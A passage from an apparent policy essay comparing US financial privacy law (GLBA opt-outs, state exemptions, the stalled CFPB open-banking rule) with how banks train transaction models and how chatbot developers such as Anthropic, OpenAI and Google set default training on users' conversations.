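The accounting firm Ernst & Young made the largest forecast. In 2000 it studied financial companies with 30% of the industry's revenue and concluded that opt-in would cost their customers $17 billion a year. Fred Cate, a law professor who opposed stricter rules, cited that figure to the Senate Banking Committee, along with an extrapolation of $56 billion for the whole industry, or more than $500 per US household. The estimate included the cost of less well-targeted advertising. Ernst & Young found that companies without shared data would send three to six times as much direct marketing.

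Cate and the economist Michael Staten made a more detailed forecast for the credit card company MBNA. They estimated that even the mildest opt-in they considered, which applied only to sharing with outside companies, would lead MBNA to send offers to 109 million people who should not have received them. The response rate would fall by 18%, and the cost of direct mail for each new account would rise by 22%. Net income would drop by a further 8% because some of the new customers would be less creditworthy or use their cards less.

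These figures depend heavily on how many people would agree. Cate thought that almost none would agree and that an opt-in rule for existing customers amounted to a ban. Hatch replied that companies could pay for consent, perhaps with frequent flyer miles. Cate doubted that payment would help, because Americans threw away 52% of unsolicited commercial mail unopened, so many would never see the offer.

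But he accepted that getting an answer was comparatively easy when someone was opening an account, since they had to respond to continue. His argument is therefore mainly about the cost of reaching people by post and telephone. It applies poorly to an AI developer, which can ask users on screen the next time they open the chatbot. Anyone who ignores the question might still refuse by default, but the developer would learn this without making 4.8 phone calls.

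Dugan's testimony gives another reason to doubt that opt-in for outside sharing would have been so costly. In an American Bankers Association survey of about 400 banks, roughly 89% did not share data in a way that required GLBA's opt-out. An opt-in rule that covered only the same sharing would not have required those banks to ask customers for consent. The costs would have fallen mostly on the others, which may have included many of the largest banks, and would have been much higher if the rule had also covered affiliates. The forecasts also did not count the value of the privacy that customers would have kept. And if data sharing saved an average household $500 a year, companies should have found it easy to persuade customers to allow it.

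### What happened after the laws changed

Good before-and-after evidence is scarce. North Dakota switched from opt-in to opt-out and back, but the opt-out law lasted only about a year, and the banks said they were not selling data anyway. A study of prices there would probably have found little change, whichever side was right about opt-in.

The warning about jobs in Fargo was doubtful from the start. North Dakota's law protects customers who live in the state, so a bank could not escape it by moving a call centre to Minnesota. A centre that handled only Minnesotans' accounts would have had little reason to move. Cobb (2002) noted in *Voters want their privacy* that the state had a privacy law before GLBA. Some of the centres presumably opened while it was in force.

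The most useful evidence comes from the San Francisco area, where San Mateo County, Daly City and some other local governments passed opt-in ordinances before SB1 took effect. In *Screening Incentives and Privacy Protection in Financial Markets* (2015), the economists Jin-Hyuk Kim and Liad Wagman compared mortgage lending in counties with and without such rules. Lenders rejected fewer applications in the opt-in counties, but foreclosure rates there were higher during the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Kim and Wagman argue that a lender has more reason to check applicants' data carefully if it can sell that data.

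If they are right, opt-in made mortgages easier to get but riskier, which neither side had predicted in the Senate hearing. The comparison involves only a handful of neighbouring counties during an exceptional housing boom, so other differences between the counties could have produced the result. It also does not show whether opt-in raised prices or increased junk mail, the industry's main predictions.

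### How GLBA has kept newer rights from bank customers

Few states used their freedom to go beyond GLBA, and many have used the Act as a reason to exempt financial companies from their general privacy laws. Between January 2018 and July 2024, 18 states passed such laws. All of them let people find out what data a company holds about them, ask the company to delete it, and take a copy to a competitor. Fifteen require consent before a company collects or uses sensitive data, which in many states includes a person's precise location. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in its November 2024 report that all 18 exempt financial data, financial companies or both.

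California exempts only the data that GLBA covers. The other 17 states also exempt financial institutions themselves, and most extend the exemption to affiliates. GLBA defines financial institutions broadly, so the exemption can cover payday lenders, debt collectors and payment processors as well as banks. Minnesota and Oregon use narrower definitions.

Suppose someone browses an online lender's website but never applies for a loan, and the lender records the visit for advertising. The visitor has not obtained a financial product, so GLBA's opt-out probably does not apply. California's privacy law can still apply. Most other state privacy laws exempt the lender as a company, so the visitor probably has no rights under those laws or GLBA.

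Even a bank's customers have no right under GLBA to have their data deleted, though they can object to some disclosures. The difference matters for AI because a deletion right can also apply to data that a company keeps and uses itself. The exemptions have become more important as financial companies find new ways to make money from their records. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau points to advertising businesses at Chase and PayPal that use data on customers' behaviour.

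GLBA did not require any of the exemptions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau thought federal banking law was unlikely to override general privacy laws of this kind, and it urged states to reconsider the exemptions. Legislators had some reason to avoid giving banks two sets of rules. For example, banks must keep certain records, so they could not delete everything on request. But the state laws already limit the right to deletion.

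Montana and Connecticut narrowed their exemptions for financial companies in 2025, effective October 2025 and July 2026 respectively. They no longer exempt every company that GLBA counts as a financial institution, but they still exempt banks, credit unions, insurers and the data GLBA covers. The changes mainly affect companies such as payday and online lenders, and only for data outside GLBA, so they do almost nothing for someone with an ordinary bank account.

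## Training AI on bank and payment records

Banks and payment companies have started training large AI models on their customers' records. GLBA has no provision on this practice. Its opt-out applies only when a company discloses information to outsiders, so a bank can train a model on its own records even if customers object. Other rules apply if an outside vendor helps build the model, or if the bank removes customers' names and sells the data.

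In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adopted a rule that requires apps to get a customer's permission before collecting their data from their bank. Even with permission, an app may use the data only for the service the customer asked for. A court has stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule, and the agency is rewriting it.

### Models that learn from transactions

One of the more detailed accounts comes from Revolut, a London-based company that offers accounts, payments and share trading. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models trained on 26 million user records from 111 countries. The records contain 24 billion events from 25 months between 2023 and 2025, an average of more than 900 per record. Besides payments, the events include share trades, communications with the customer and movements around the app. Each record also includes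 background details such as the customer's region, subscription plan and how their balance ranks against other people's.

The training works a little like that of a language model. The software hides some details of an event, such as the type of merchant, and adjusts the model's parameters to make it better at filling in those details from the rest of the customer's history. The finished model converts a customer's history into a list of numbers, which a much smaller model can use to predict something the company wants to know.

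The researchers tested PRAGMA on six tasks, including detecting fraud and scoring credit, as well as recommending products and estimating "lifetime value", or how much a customer will be worth to the company. They report that it beat specialised models across these areas. However, they published only relative improvements because the absolute figures are commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't tell how much extra fraud it would catch. According to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting businesses' cash flow, PRAGMA only modestly improved predictions of whether a subscription payment would recur, and making the model a hundred times larger barely helped.

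Visa has built at least two such models. Its researchers trained the one described in *TransactionGPT* (2025) on billions of real transactions. It detected anomalous transactions significantly better than a model Visa was already using, and it can generate likely future transactions. *TREASURE* (2025) describes a model that combines data on consumers' behaviour with signals from the payment network. *CADENCE* describes a model trained on six billion card transactions to predict the details of each cardholder's next transaction, including the merchant. The Brazilian digital bank Nubank has trained a similar model on consumers' transactions.

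It is unclear what any of these companies told their customers about the training. Ostroukhov and colleagues describe Revolut's data as "fully anonymised", but customers may still not have known that their records were used for training. In the United States, a bank's GLBA notice would not have to mention such training.

### Four ways to build the same model

Suppose Anna's bank wants a model that detects fraud and predicts what customers will spend. Anna has opted out of everything she can. The bank could train the model itself, hire a vendor, or sell customer records to a company that wants to build one. A vendor may want to use the records only for the bank's model, or also to improve its own products.

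| What the bank does | Does it disclose protected information? | Main rule | Limit on the recipient's use | Does Anna's opt-out stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model itself | No | None on disclosure | No recipient | No |
| Sends records to a vendor that works only for the bank | Yes | Exception for service providers or for fraud prevention | Only the purpose of the disclosure | No |
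| Sends records to a vendor that also improves its own product | Yes | Probably the ordinary opt-out rule | Limits on passing the data on, but not on the vendor's own use | Probably |
| Sells records without names, addresses or account numbers | Probably not | Probably none | None | No |

Regulation P, in the Code of Federal Regulations, does not mention model training, so these answers come from applying its rules to that use. The answers marked "probably" are the most open to dispute.

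### Training inside the bank

Anna's opt-out does not stop the bank from training its own model on her records, because the bank is not disclosing them to anyone. A corporate group can also pool its affiliates' account histories to train a single model, since GLBA does not restrict sharing between affiliates.

If the bank rents a cloud company's computers for the training, it does send records outside the bank. One of the exceptions for service providers would ordinarily cover this, so customers still could not object, but the cloud company could not use the records for its own purposes.

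The case for letting banks train AI on customers' records without a right to object is much stronger for fraud models than for spending models. A fraud model protects the customers whose records it learns from, and it would work less well if fraudsters could remove theirs. A model that predicts how much money the bank can make from Anna mainly benefits the bank. GLBA treats the two alike because Anna's right to object depends on who receives her data, not on what the bank does with it.

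Other laws limit how a bank can use the finished model. A mortgage lawyer points out in National Mortgage Professional's *The GLBA Compliance Gap Your AI Deployment Just Opened* (2026) that a lender must give rejected applicants the specific reasons it actually considered, even if a model produced them. A model that uses postcodes or surnames as stand-ins for race can also give applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. These laws may make a bank more careful about what it builds, but they do not let Anna keep her records out of the training data.

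Anna's opt-out matters again if the bank shares the results. A prediction of her spending is still information about an identifiable customer, so the bank could not sell it to a furniture shop if she has opted out. It is less clear whether the bank could sell the model itself. The model's parameters don't normally name anybody, so the bank could argue that they are not protected information. That argument would be weaker if the model could reproduce recognisable customer records.

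### Vendors that serve the bank

A vendor that receives records under the exception for fraud prevention may use them only to prevent fraud, but the exception is not limited to fraud against the bank that supplied them. The vendor could reasonably argue that it may train one fraud model on data from several banks and run it for all of them. Banks would probably want this, since a criminal who has defrauded one bank's customers may target another's. The vendor could not make the same argument for a model that identifies people who might want a loan.

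Visa similarly receives transaction records mainly because banks need it to process card payments, which is also an exception to the opt-out. Training a model to spot suspicious payments fits that purpose well, but selling retailers predictions about where a named cardholder will shop next would not. A model that has learned to predict a cardholder's next transaction could help with either job. This makes the reuse limit harder to apply to a general model than to a customer list handed over for one task, because a regulator would have to monitor what the company does with the model for as long as it is in use.

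AI developers are often not financial companies, and Maarec (2025), in *Examining How Existing Federal Consumer Privacy Laws Apply to the Open Banking Ecosystem*, warns that the reuse limit may not apply to a recipient that is not a financial institution. The text of Regulation P suggests that it does apply. The regulation covers outside companies "that are not financial institutions" but receive protected information from one, and its reuse limits refer simply to "the third party". A developer that ignored the limit because it is not a financial institution would be taking a considerable legal risk.

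### Vendors that also serve themselves

The exception for service providers is narrower than the one for fraud, because the contract must limit the vendor to the purpose for which the bank supplied the records. The lawyer in National Mortgage Professional argues that a vendor that uses borrowers' information to improve a commercial model is building its own product. The disclosure may then fall outside the exception, in which case the bank would have to give its customers notice and a chance to opt out.

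A vendor could plausibly argue that improving its software is part of the service if the improvement goes only to the bank that supplied the data, but the argument is less plausible if the vendor sells the improved model to that bank's competitors. The lawyer's reading fits the regulation's wording, though the lawyer's firm advises lenders on compliance and so has some interest in persuading them that their contracts need work. The lawyer suggests a contract that bans retention and training unless the lender has expressly authorised them in writing.

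If the exception does not apply, the bank can still share the records of customers who received notice and did not object. Like a company that buys a customer list, the vendor could then use those records for its own purposes, including to train any model it chose.

Those customers might not learn much from the notice, because the standard form describes this kind of sharing only as marketing by outside companies. Someone who tolerates marketing but dislikes AI training would have no obvious reason to object.

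Data can also reach an AI developer by accident. The lawyer gives the example of an underwriter who pastes a borrower's bank statement into a consumer chatbot and asks for a summary. The lender has then disclosed the statement without a contract limiting its use, and may have no record of doing so. OpenAI's June 2025 consumer privacy policy, unlike its business terms, allowed training on what users typed unless they opted out. A setting in the underwriter's account, which the borrower cannot see or change, could therefore determine whether the statement ends up in a training set.

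### Selling records without names

Anna's bank can probably sell her transaction history to an AI developer without telling her if it first removes her name, address, account numbers and other identifiers. Regulation P does not protect such "blind data", so neither her opt-out nor the reuse limits would apply.

A long purchase history can identify someone without naming them. Suppose a record shows coffee purchases near a particular office every weekday, a monthly payment to a small nursery and a train ticket bought on 3 May. A colleague who knows these things about Anna could pick out her record and then read everything else in it, including what she buys at the pharmacy.

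A model like Revolut's needs this sort of detail because it learns from the order and timing of each person's events, so the data must keep those events together. Ostroukhov and colleagues call the data "fully anonymised", but they also call each history "pseudonymised", which usually means a code has replaced the person's name. Someone who can link the code or the pattern of events to a person can recover the rest of that person's history.

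A US bank would still have a strong legal defence for selling such records. Under Regulation P, a company that follows one of the rule's examples, where the example applies, has complied with the rule, and blind data is one of those examples. A critic could answer that the main definition requires data that does not identify a consumer, and that a history traceable to Anna fails this test even without her name. The phrase "such as" before the list of identifiers gives that argument some support.

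Removing names reduces the risk of casual misuse, and a model cannot repeat a name that was never in its training data. But a buyer could still try to identify customers by matching the records with other data it holds. The bank's contract might prohibit this, though Regulation P does not require such a ban. Removing Anna's name also does not address her objection if she does not want to help build an AI product.

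### A rule that limits use

Open banking is the sharing of account data with other companies at the customer's request, such as with a budgeting app that needs to see transactions. Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act gives people a right to obtain electronic information about their accounts. The CFPB's 2024 rule sets out how banks must provide it to consumers and to companies acting for them. Maarec lists the data the rule covers, including balances, upcoming bills and 24 months of transactions from deposit accounts and credit cards.

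Suppose Anna wants to use a budgeting app. The app must give her a separate document that names the app and her bank, describes the service and the types of data involved, and explains how long access will last and how to end it. The app can't get her data from the bank until she signs. Her permission covers at most one year of data collection unless she renews it, and it must be as easy to withdraw as it was to give. If she asks, the app must also name the companies it has shared her data with, whereas a GLBA notice only has to describe such companies by category.

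Even after Anna consents, the app may collect, use and keep her data only as "reasonably necessary" to provide the product or service she requested, under the CFPB's *§ 1033.421 Third party obligations*. Targeted advertising, selling other products to her and selling her data do not count as part of that service. The same limits apply to any company that gets the data from the app.

The app cannot avoid these limits by listing more purposes in the document Anna signs. The commentary to the CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Final Rule* (2024) explains that the scope of a service depends on what the public generally understands it to include. Budgeting and payments are different services even within one app, so each needs its own authorisation.

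GLBA already partly protects data that people send to an app. As Maarec explains, a financial company that receives data at the customer's direction may use it only within the scope of that direction. But that scope depends largely on how the company words its request. If Anna agrees to let the app use her data "to provide our services and develop new products", her consent may cover a great deal of AI training. Under the 2024 rule, the same wording would not expand what the app may do with her data.

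### When training counts as improving the service

The rule does not mention AI training, but it permits uses "reasonably necessary to improve the product or service the consumer requested". Some cases are fairly clear. The budgeting app could use Anna's transactions to train a model that sorts purchases into groceries, rent and travel more accurately, but not to train a credit-scoring model for a separate lending business. It could also train a fraud model, since the rule allows uses reasonably necessary to prevent fraud.

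A general model would be harder to fit within the rule. If a budgeting app trained a model like PRAGMA on data from its users' banks, the model might improve the budgeting service but also recommend products, and those recommendations look like the cross-selling that the rule forbids. The app would have to limit which tasks it used the model for, or train a narrower one.

The limit could also loosen over time. If most budgeting apps add a chatbot that answers questions about money, the public may start to see it as part of the service. Companies could then more easily defend training it on customers' transactions as improving the service.

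In one respect, Anna has less choice under the rule than users of many chatbots, who can opt out of training and keep using the product. The rule's text gives her a right to withdraw the app's access altogether, but no separate right to refuse product improvement. That may be reasonable if the improvement is confined to the service she chose, but she would need to trust the company behind the app to decide where that service ends, or rely on a regulator to check.

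### Objections from fintech firms and banks

Many companies and consumer groups supported the "reasonably necessary" standard when the CFPB proposed it. Most of the criticism came from fintechs (technology companies that offer financial services) and their trade associations. According to the CFPB, some thought the standard was stricter than other privacy laws and would deprive consumers of meaningful control. One data aggregator, a company that collects account data for apps, wanted companies to be allowed to reuse data they already held when a customer later requested another product. Others argued that Congress had meant to let people use their data as they preferred.

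The CFPB based its answer on the wording of the statute. Besides the individual, only "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of" that person can claim the right to the data. The agency reasoned that a company using the data for its own benefit is not acting on the customer's behalf. It also pointed out that a company could offer an activity such as targeted advertising as a separate product to customers who wanted it. Anna could therefore still agree to an unusual use of her data, but an app could not attach that use to a budgeting service.

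Some critics also complained that the rule would treat fintechs and banks unequally. This objection has some merit. Anna's bank could use her transactions to train a model for lending and advertising, while the budgeting app could use its copy of the same transactions only for budgeting. The CFPB's reading of the statute explains why it could restrict the app, but not why the bank should have so much more freedom. A similar limit on banks would also remove the inequality, but would probably require new legislation.

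Some consumer advocates and bank trade groups supported the restrictions on advertising, cross-selling and data sales. This was an easy position for the banks because the restrictions applied to data that other companies obtained from them, not to the banks' own use of data. Other commenters thought the standard was too weak to control aggregators or later uses of the data.

Banks disliked having to hand over the data. They argued that the law required them to share it only with the consumer and not with "third-party middlemen", according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*. The 2024 rule also stopped banks from charging for access. JPMorgan Chase said fees would help pay for a secure system to protect customers' data.

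### The lawsuit and the rewrite

The largest institutions were due to comply with the rule by 1 April 2026 and the smallest by 1 April 2030, according to the CFPB. Two national banking associations sued in a federal court in Kentucky to block it. In May 2025, under new leadership, the agency sided with the banks and asked the court to strike down its own rule. On 29 July it instead asked for a pause so that it could write a new version, as Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* recounts. The court agreed the same day and required regular progress reports, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Section 1033 Open Banking Rule Stayed as CFPB Initiates New Rulemaking* (2025).

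The agency then invited comments on basic questions, including who may collect data for a consumer and who should pay for it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment*. In October 2025 the court barred it from enforcing the 2024 rule. Cooley's *Personal Financial Data Rights Interim Final Rule Expected Soon* reported that the agency planned to issue a quick interim rule because it expected to run out of money by the end of that year. After receiving $145 million, it decided to return to the ordinary procedure, with full public comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026).

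The first compliance date passed without enforcement. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) describes a rule that "exists on paper, but not in practice". In August 2026 the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review, which is usually one of the last steps before publication. The text was not yet public, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026).

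Most of the public argument has been about fees. According to a law firm's analysis cited in PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*, the agency was considering letting banks charge for access after a certain number of free requests. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reported that experts expect either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on how the proposal handles fees. Whether the new version will keep the limit on secondary use is unknown. While the 2024 rule goes unenforced, an app that trains AI on its users' bank data is bound mainly by GLBA and the terms its users accepted.

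## AI chatbots that train on users' conversations by default

No federal law gives Americans a right like GLBA's to object when a chatbot developer trains on their conversations. Whether the developer may do so depends mainly on its terms and a setting in the user's account. Of the six US developers whose policies King and colleagues studied in 2025, Anthropic was the last to allow training by default. It had previously offered the same chatbot with training off by default, so its change shows more clearly than the other cases what a company does when it switches defaults.

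### Anthropic's change of default

In June 2024 Anthropic stated that it did not train its generative models on users' data without "explicit permission" and had not done so up to then (quoted in Willison, 2024). An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to train on a conversation if its systems had flagged it for a safety review, the user had reported it, or the user had explicitly opted in. Reporting included using the feedback buttons. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) pointed out that someone who clicked a thumbs up or thumbs down could be giving Anthropic permission to train on the exchange.

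On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of its programming tool, Claude Code, on those plans. The old terms still applied to businesses, government agencies and schools with commercial contracts, and to software developers who connect their own products to Claude. The exemption depended on having a commercial contract. Pro and Max subscribers pay but were not exempt, so they don't fit King and colleagues' description of a two-tier system in which paying customers get privacy by default.

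New users would choose at sign-up whether to allow training, and existing users would see a pop-up. Existing users originally had until 28 September to decide, but Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* records that the company moved the deadline to 8 October. This gave them 41 days, compared with the 30 that Regulation P treats as sufficient for a financial opt-out. The new terms applied immediately to anyone who accepted sooner.

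After the deadline, people had to make a selection to keep using Claude. A user who ignored the pop-up would eventually lose access to the chatbot but had not agreed to anything, whereas under the financial rule, customers who throw the notice away have in effect agreed to have their data shared.

The pop-up's layout gave Anthropic back much of the advantage of a default. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent*, the pop-up had a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now" button and a small training switch that was already on. Anyone who pressed "Accept" without changing the switch both accepted the new terms and allowed training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called the change a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic described it as "giving users the choice", though under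 the old policy users had not needed to do anything to keep their chats out of training.

Users who left the same switch on also agreed to let Anthropic keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days, so someone who did not mind training might still have had a reason to turn it off.

The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats. Suppose Anna asked Claude about a medical diagnosis in June 2025, then pressed "Accept" in September without noticing the training switch. If she resumed the June chat in December to ask about another symptom, Anthropic could use it for training and keep it for five years. The company's notice made no exception for messages written before the change.

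Anna could still limit the effect. Anthropic promised not to use conversations she deleted for future training. If she turned the switch off, Anthropic would also exclude her stored chats from future training runs, but not from runs that had already begun, according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. Under both the old policy and the new one, she could not keep flagged conversations from being used to train safety systems.

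### The company's reasons and the critics' objections

Anthropic said that users who allowed training would help it detect harmful content more accurately, flag fewer harmless conversations, and make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It said longer storage would support both harm detection and model improvement.

The first reason is plausible even though the old policy already let Anthropic train its safety systems on flagged conversations. Flagged chats are a skewed sample, with few of the ordinary conversations the systems should leave alone, so adding everyday chats could plausibly reduce false alarms. The commercial motive is just as plausible. King and colleagues write that developers have already scraped as much English text from the web as they can, which gives them a strong incentive to collect more from their own customers.

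Another argument for training by default is fairness, since people who refuse to contribute can still use the better model, while those who allow training bear the privacy risk. ITIF used similar reasoning to defend opt-out rules, and it fits chatbots better than it fits the sale of a mortgage list. However, the developer also profits from the better model, and users have no practical way to tell what their chats added to it or what risk they took.

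*Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, Stanford CIS's article on the Stanford study, called Anthropic's update a "quiet change". That is a little unfair, since Anthropic announced it publicly and showed users a pop-up. The Decoder made a stronger criticism of the pop-up's design. It called the design a dark pattern, meaning an interface that steers people towards the choice the company prefers, and argued that it broke European law, under which a pre-ticked box is not valid consent.

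The legal part of that criticism depends on whether Anthropic needed consent. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also lets a company use personal data without consent for its "legitimate interests", unless people's rights and freedoms outweigh those interests. King and colleagues found that every company in their study that mentioned the regulation relied on this ground. If Anthropic relied on it for chats, the pre-set switch would not by itself make the training unlawful. The dispute would be about whether users' rights and freedoms outweighed the company's interests, as it was when Meta began training on Europeans' posts.

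Anthropic has revised its privacy policy several times since, but none of the changes it lists for 2026 reversed the training rule. In January it added a link to a policy on health data and reorganised some regional sections. The July changes dealt with identity checks, research participation and tasks that Claude carries out in other companies' apps. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* called that version the most substantive since September 2025. In its summary of the July version, Anthropic repeated that users could control whether their conversations helped to improve its models.

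### How the companies' settings compare

The table covers adults with personal accounts. Apart from Anthropic's and Meta's, the entries draw on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and Microsoft's help page on Copilot's privacy controls. The Meta row reports what King and colleagues found in Meta's policies in May 2025.

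| Chatbot | Training by default | Where the control is | Does opting out reach past chats? | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes | Settings, Privacy, "Help Improve our AI models" | Yes, for future training runs | Use of flagged chats for safety systems |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Settings, Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | OpenAI promises only to exclude new ones | Training on chats the user rates, and on data under separate settings |
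| Gemini (Google) | Yes | Gemini Apps Activity, "Keep Activity" | No, future chats only | Use of feedback and anonymised data |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes | Privacy, "Training on conversation activity" and "Training on voice conversations" | No, future chats only | Other product improvement, advertising and security uses |
| Meta AI (Meta) | Yes | No clear control | No clear opt-out | No clear opt-out |

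Switching off a chatbot's training setting takes far less effort than opting out of data sharing did in 2001, when some bank customers had to print a form and post it. Paperwork therefore wouldn't explain a low opt-out rate among chatbot users. They may not know about the setting, may not care, or may have read the developer's case for leaving it on. OpenAI makes part of its case in the setting's name, "Improve the model for everyone," which King and colleagues think is meant to make people feel guilty about refusing.

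The financial opt-out is stronger than most of these settings in that it also covers information the bank already holds. Only Anthropic makes a similar promise for stored chats. With the others, someone who opts out after two years of use cannot count on the setting to protect earlier conversations. Deleting those conversations may help, but at Google, chats that human reviewers have seen remain for up to three years even if the user deletes them.

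Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting controls both training and the saving of chats. When it is off, Google normally keeps new chats for only 72 hours, so people who want a lasting record of their conversations have to allow training. Someone who leaves the setting on may only want to be able to find old chats. OpenAI lets users refuse training and keep their history, which makes their choice about training easier to interpret.

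A single opt-out setting does not always cover all of a company's products. OpenAI has separate settings for ChatGPT's voice mode, its video tool Sora, and extra material from a user's projects in Codex, its coding tool. A request through OpenAI's privacy portal covers Sora but leaves the Codex setting unchanged. Greenpoint Financial's customers faced a similar nuisance in 2001.

Opt-outs also have exceptions for particular activities. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, its access programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even if the user has turned training off. If someone who has opted out of ChatGPT training rates an answer, OpenAI may use the entire conversation. Under a similar Gemini rule, feedback can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats and any files in them. People who click thumbs-down probably expect to send only a complaint about one answer.

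Google trains on text chats unless the user objects, but a separate setting for audio recordings and live video in the same product is off by default, according to Google's help page. For European users, Google cites legitimate interests as its legal basis for using chats to improve its models, and consent for using the recordings. A large developer can therefore ask users to opt in before training on their data. Google does not say on these pages how many people agree, so the recordings may be data that it can easily do without.

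Some users are exempt from these defaults. DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services, lists several groups whose Copilot chats Microsoft does not use for training, including people who are not signed in, users under 18 and residents of Brazil, South Korea and four other countries. Microsoft had said in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* that it would introduce training gradually across markets, partly to comply with local privacy laws. ChatGPT users who are not signed in have to turn training off themselves, and the setting applies only to the browser they are using.

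### What the Stanford study found in the policies

King and colleagues chose six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced models. By some estimates, these companies had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. They began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened new accounts to see what the chatbots showed users. They collected 28 documents and labelled them by hand, using categories based mostly on California's privacy law. A second researcher checked each set of labels.

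The researchers found that important facts were often missing from the main policy and appeared only in a help page or a notice for one product. They had to read six documents to work out what OpenAI did with chats. According to the study, companies usually email people about major changes to a main policy but not about changes to these secondary pages. A bank that uses the 2009 standard form has to answer a fixed set of questions on two pages, so its customers at least know where to look.

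The policies also differed on matters that a training switch does not settle:

- **Storage.** Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept some or all chats indefinitely. Google's usual period was 18 months.
- **Teenagers.** Anthropic did not accept users under 18, and Microsoft did not train on their chats. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI allowed accounts from the age of 13 and did not describe any different treatment, so the researchers concluded that they probably trained on those chats by default.
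- **Identifying details.** Only Microsoft described removing things such as names and telephone numbers from chats before training. Anthropic and OpenAI have since mentioned filtering sensitive or personal data, but in much vaguer terms.

Removing names does not always hide who is speaking, because other details in a conversation can identify them. The study cites a Business Insider investigation in which contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one user from the material they were shown.

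The study is better evidence of what companies told people than of what they did. Where a policy was silent or used words such as "may", King and colleagues often assumed that the company did train on the data. That assumption is reasonable for a document meant to inform consumers, but it could overstate the amount of training. The paper is also inconsistent about Google. Its text groups Google with Meta as having no clear way to opt out, but its table lists one for Google. Google's 2026 notice supports the table.

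King and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require opt-in consent for training. They also note that Apple does not train its models on users' data and that the privacy company Proton keeps no logs of chats with its assistant. These examples show that a company can offer a chatbot without such training, but not how much OpenAI or Anthropic, whose main business is building the most capable models, would lose by doing the same.

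### The missing opt-out rate

The argument over the 2001 bank notices centred on a rough opt-out rate of 5%. The company pages behind the table above don't give even a rough rate for chatbots, and King and colleagues didn't measure one, since they studied documents rather than users. The developers are in a much better position to count opt-outs than the banks were. They have to record each account's setting to follow it, so counting the accounts with training turned off would take little work.

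Anthropic could offer an especially useful comparison because it has used both opt-in and opt-out defaults for the same product. However, comparing the share of users who opted in before August 2025 with the share who left the training setting on afterwards would not isolate the effect of the default. Anthropic did not ask every user under the old policy, so much of any difference would come from the later pop-up, which asked people who had never considered the question.

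Even an exact opt-out rate from the pop-up would be an imperfect measure of users' willingness. It would count people who missed the small switch as willing and leave out anyone who stopped using Claude in protest. Experiments on web forms conflict, so the switch's default position may have changed many answers or very few. Anthropic could measure this effect among its own users by setting the switch to "off" by default for a random half of new sign-ups.

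Interpreting opt-out rates would also require knowing how many users were aware of training, since most of the chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey were not. Claude's pop-up presumably informed some of its users, but a person who joined ChatGPT years ago may never have opened the settings page. The same 5% opt-out rate would therefore have to be interpreted differently for each company.

### Changing the terms after people have signed up

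The main federal limit is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024, the FTC published guidance on changes to terms of service, *AI (and other) Companies*. It warned that a company might break the law if it began using people's data for AI training and told them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive*, 2024). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024), described the conflict behind the warning, which is that AI companies need data and can get more of it by loosening promises they have already made to customers.

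The Commission based its position on older cases. About 20 years earlier, it had charged Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading course, with changing its privacy policy to let it share customers' data with outside companies. Gateway had not notified its customers or obtained their consent, according to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024). In some later cases, the Commission made companies delete models they had built with improperly used data.

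Anthropic's change avoided the most obvious problems. The company notified users on screen, gave them several weeks to decide and did not train on old chats unless the user resumed them. A critic could still argue that training on Anna's reopened chat about her diagnosis was retroactive, since she wrote most of it under a promise that Anthropic would not train on it. Anthropic could answer that she had seen and accepted the new terms by December. The dispute would then be over whether a pre-set switch next to a large "Accept" button was enough to inform her.

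The guidance restricts changes to a default, but it gives much less protection to people whose chatbot trained on their conversations from the start. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had an opt-out from the start, so it had made no earlier promise like Anthropic's. Budnitz saw the same weakness in the case against US Bancorp, because a law that mainly requires companies to keep their promises gives them a reason to promise less.

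### State privacy laws

California's privacy law is the broadest in the United States, and all six developers in the Stanford study must follow it for Californian customers. According to King and colleagues, it lets people find out what a company has collected about them, correct it or have it deleted. People can also stop the company from selling or sharing it, and limit the use and disclosure of sensitive information. A company may not treat them worse for using these rights.

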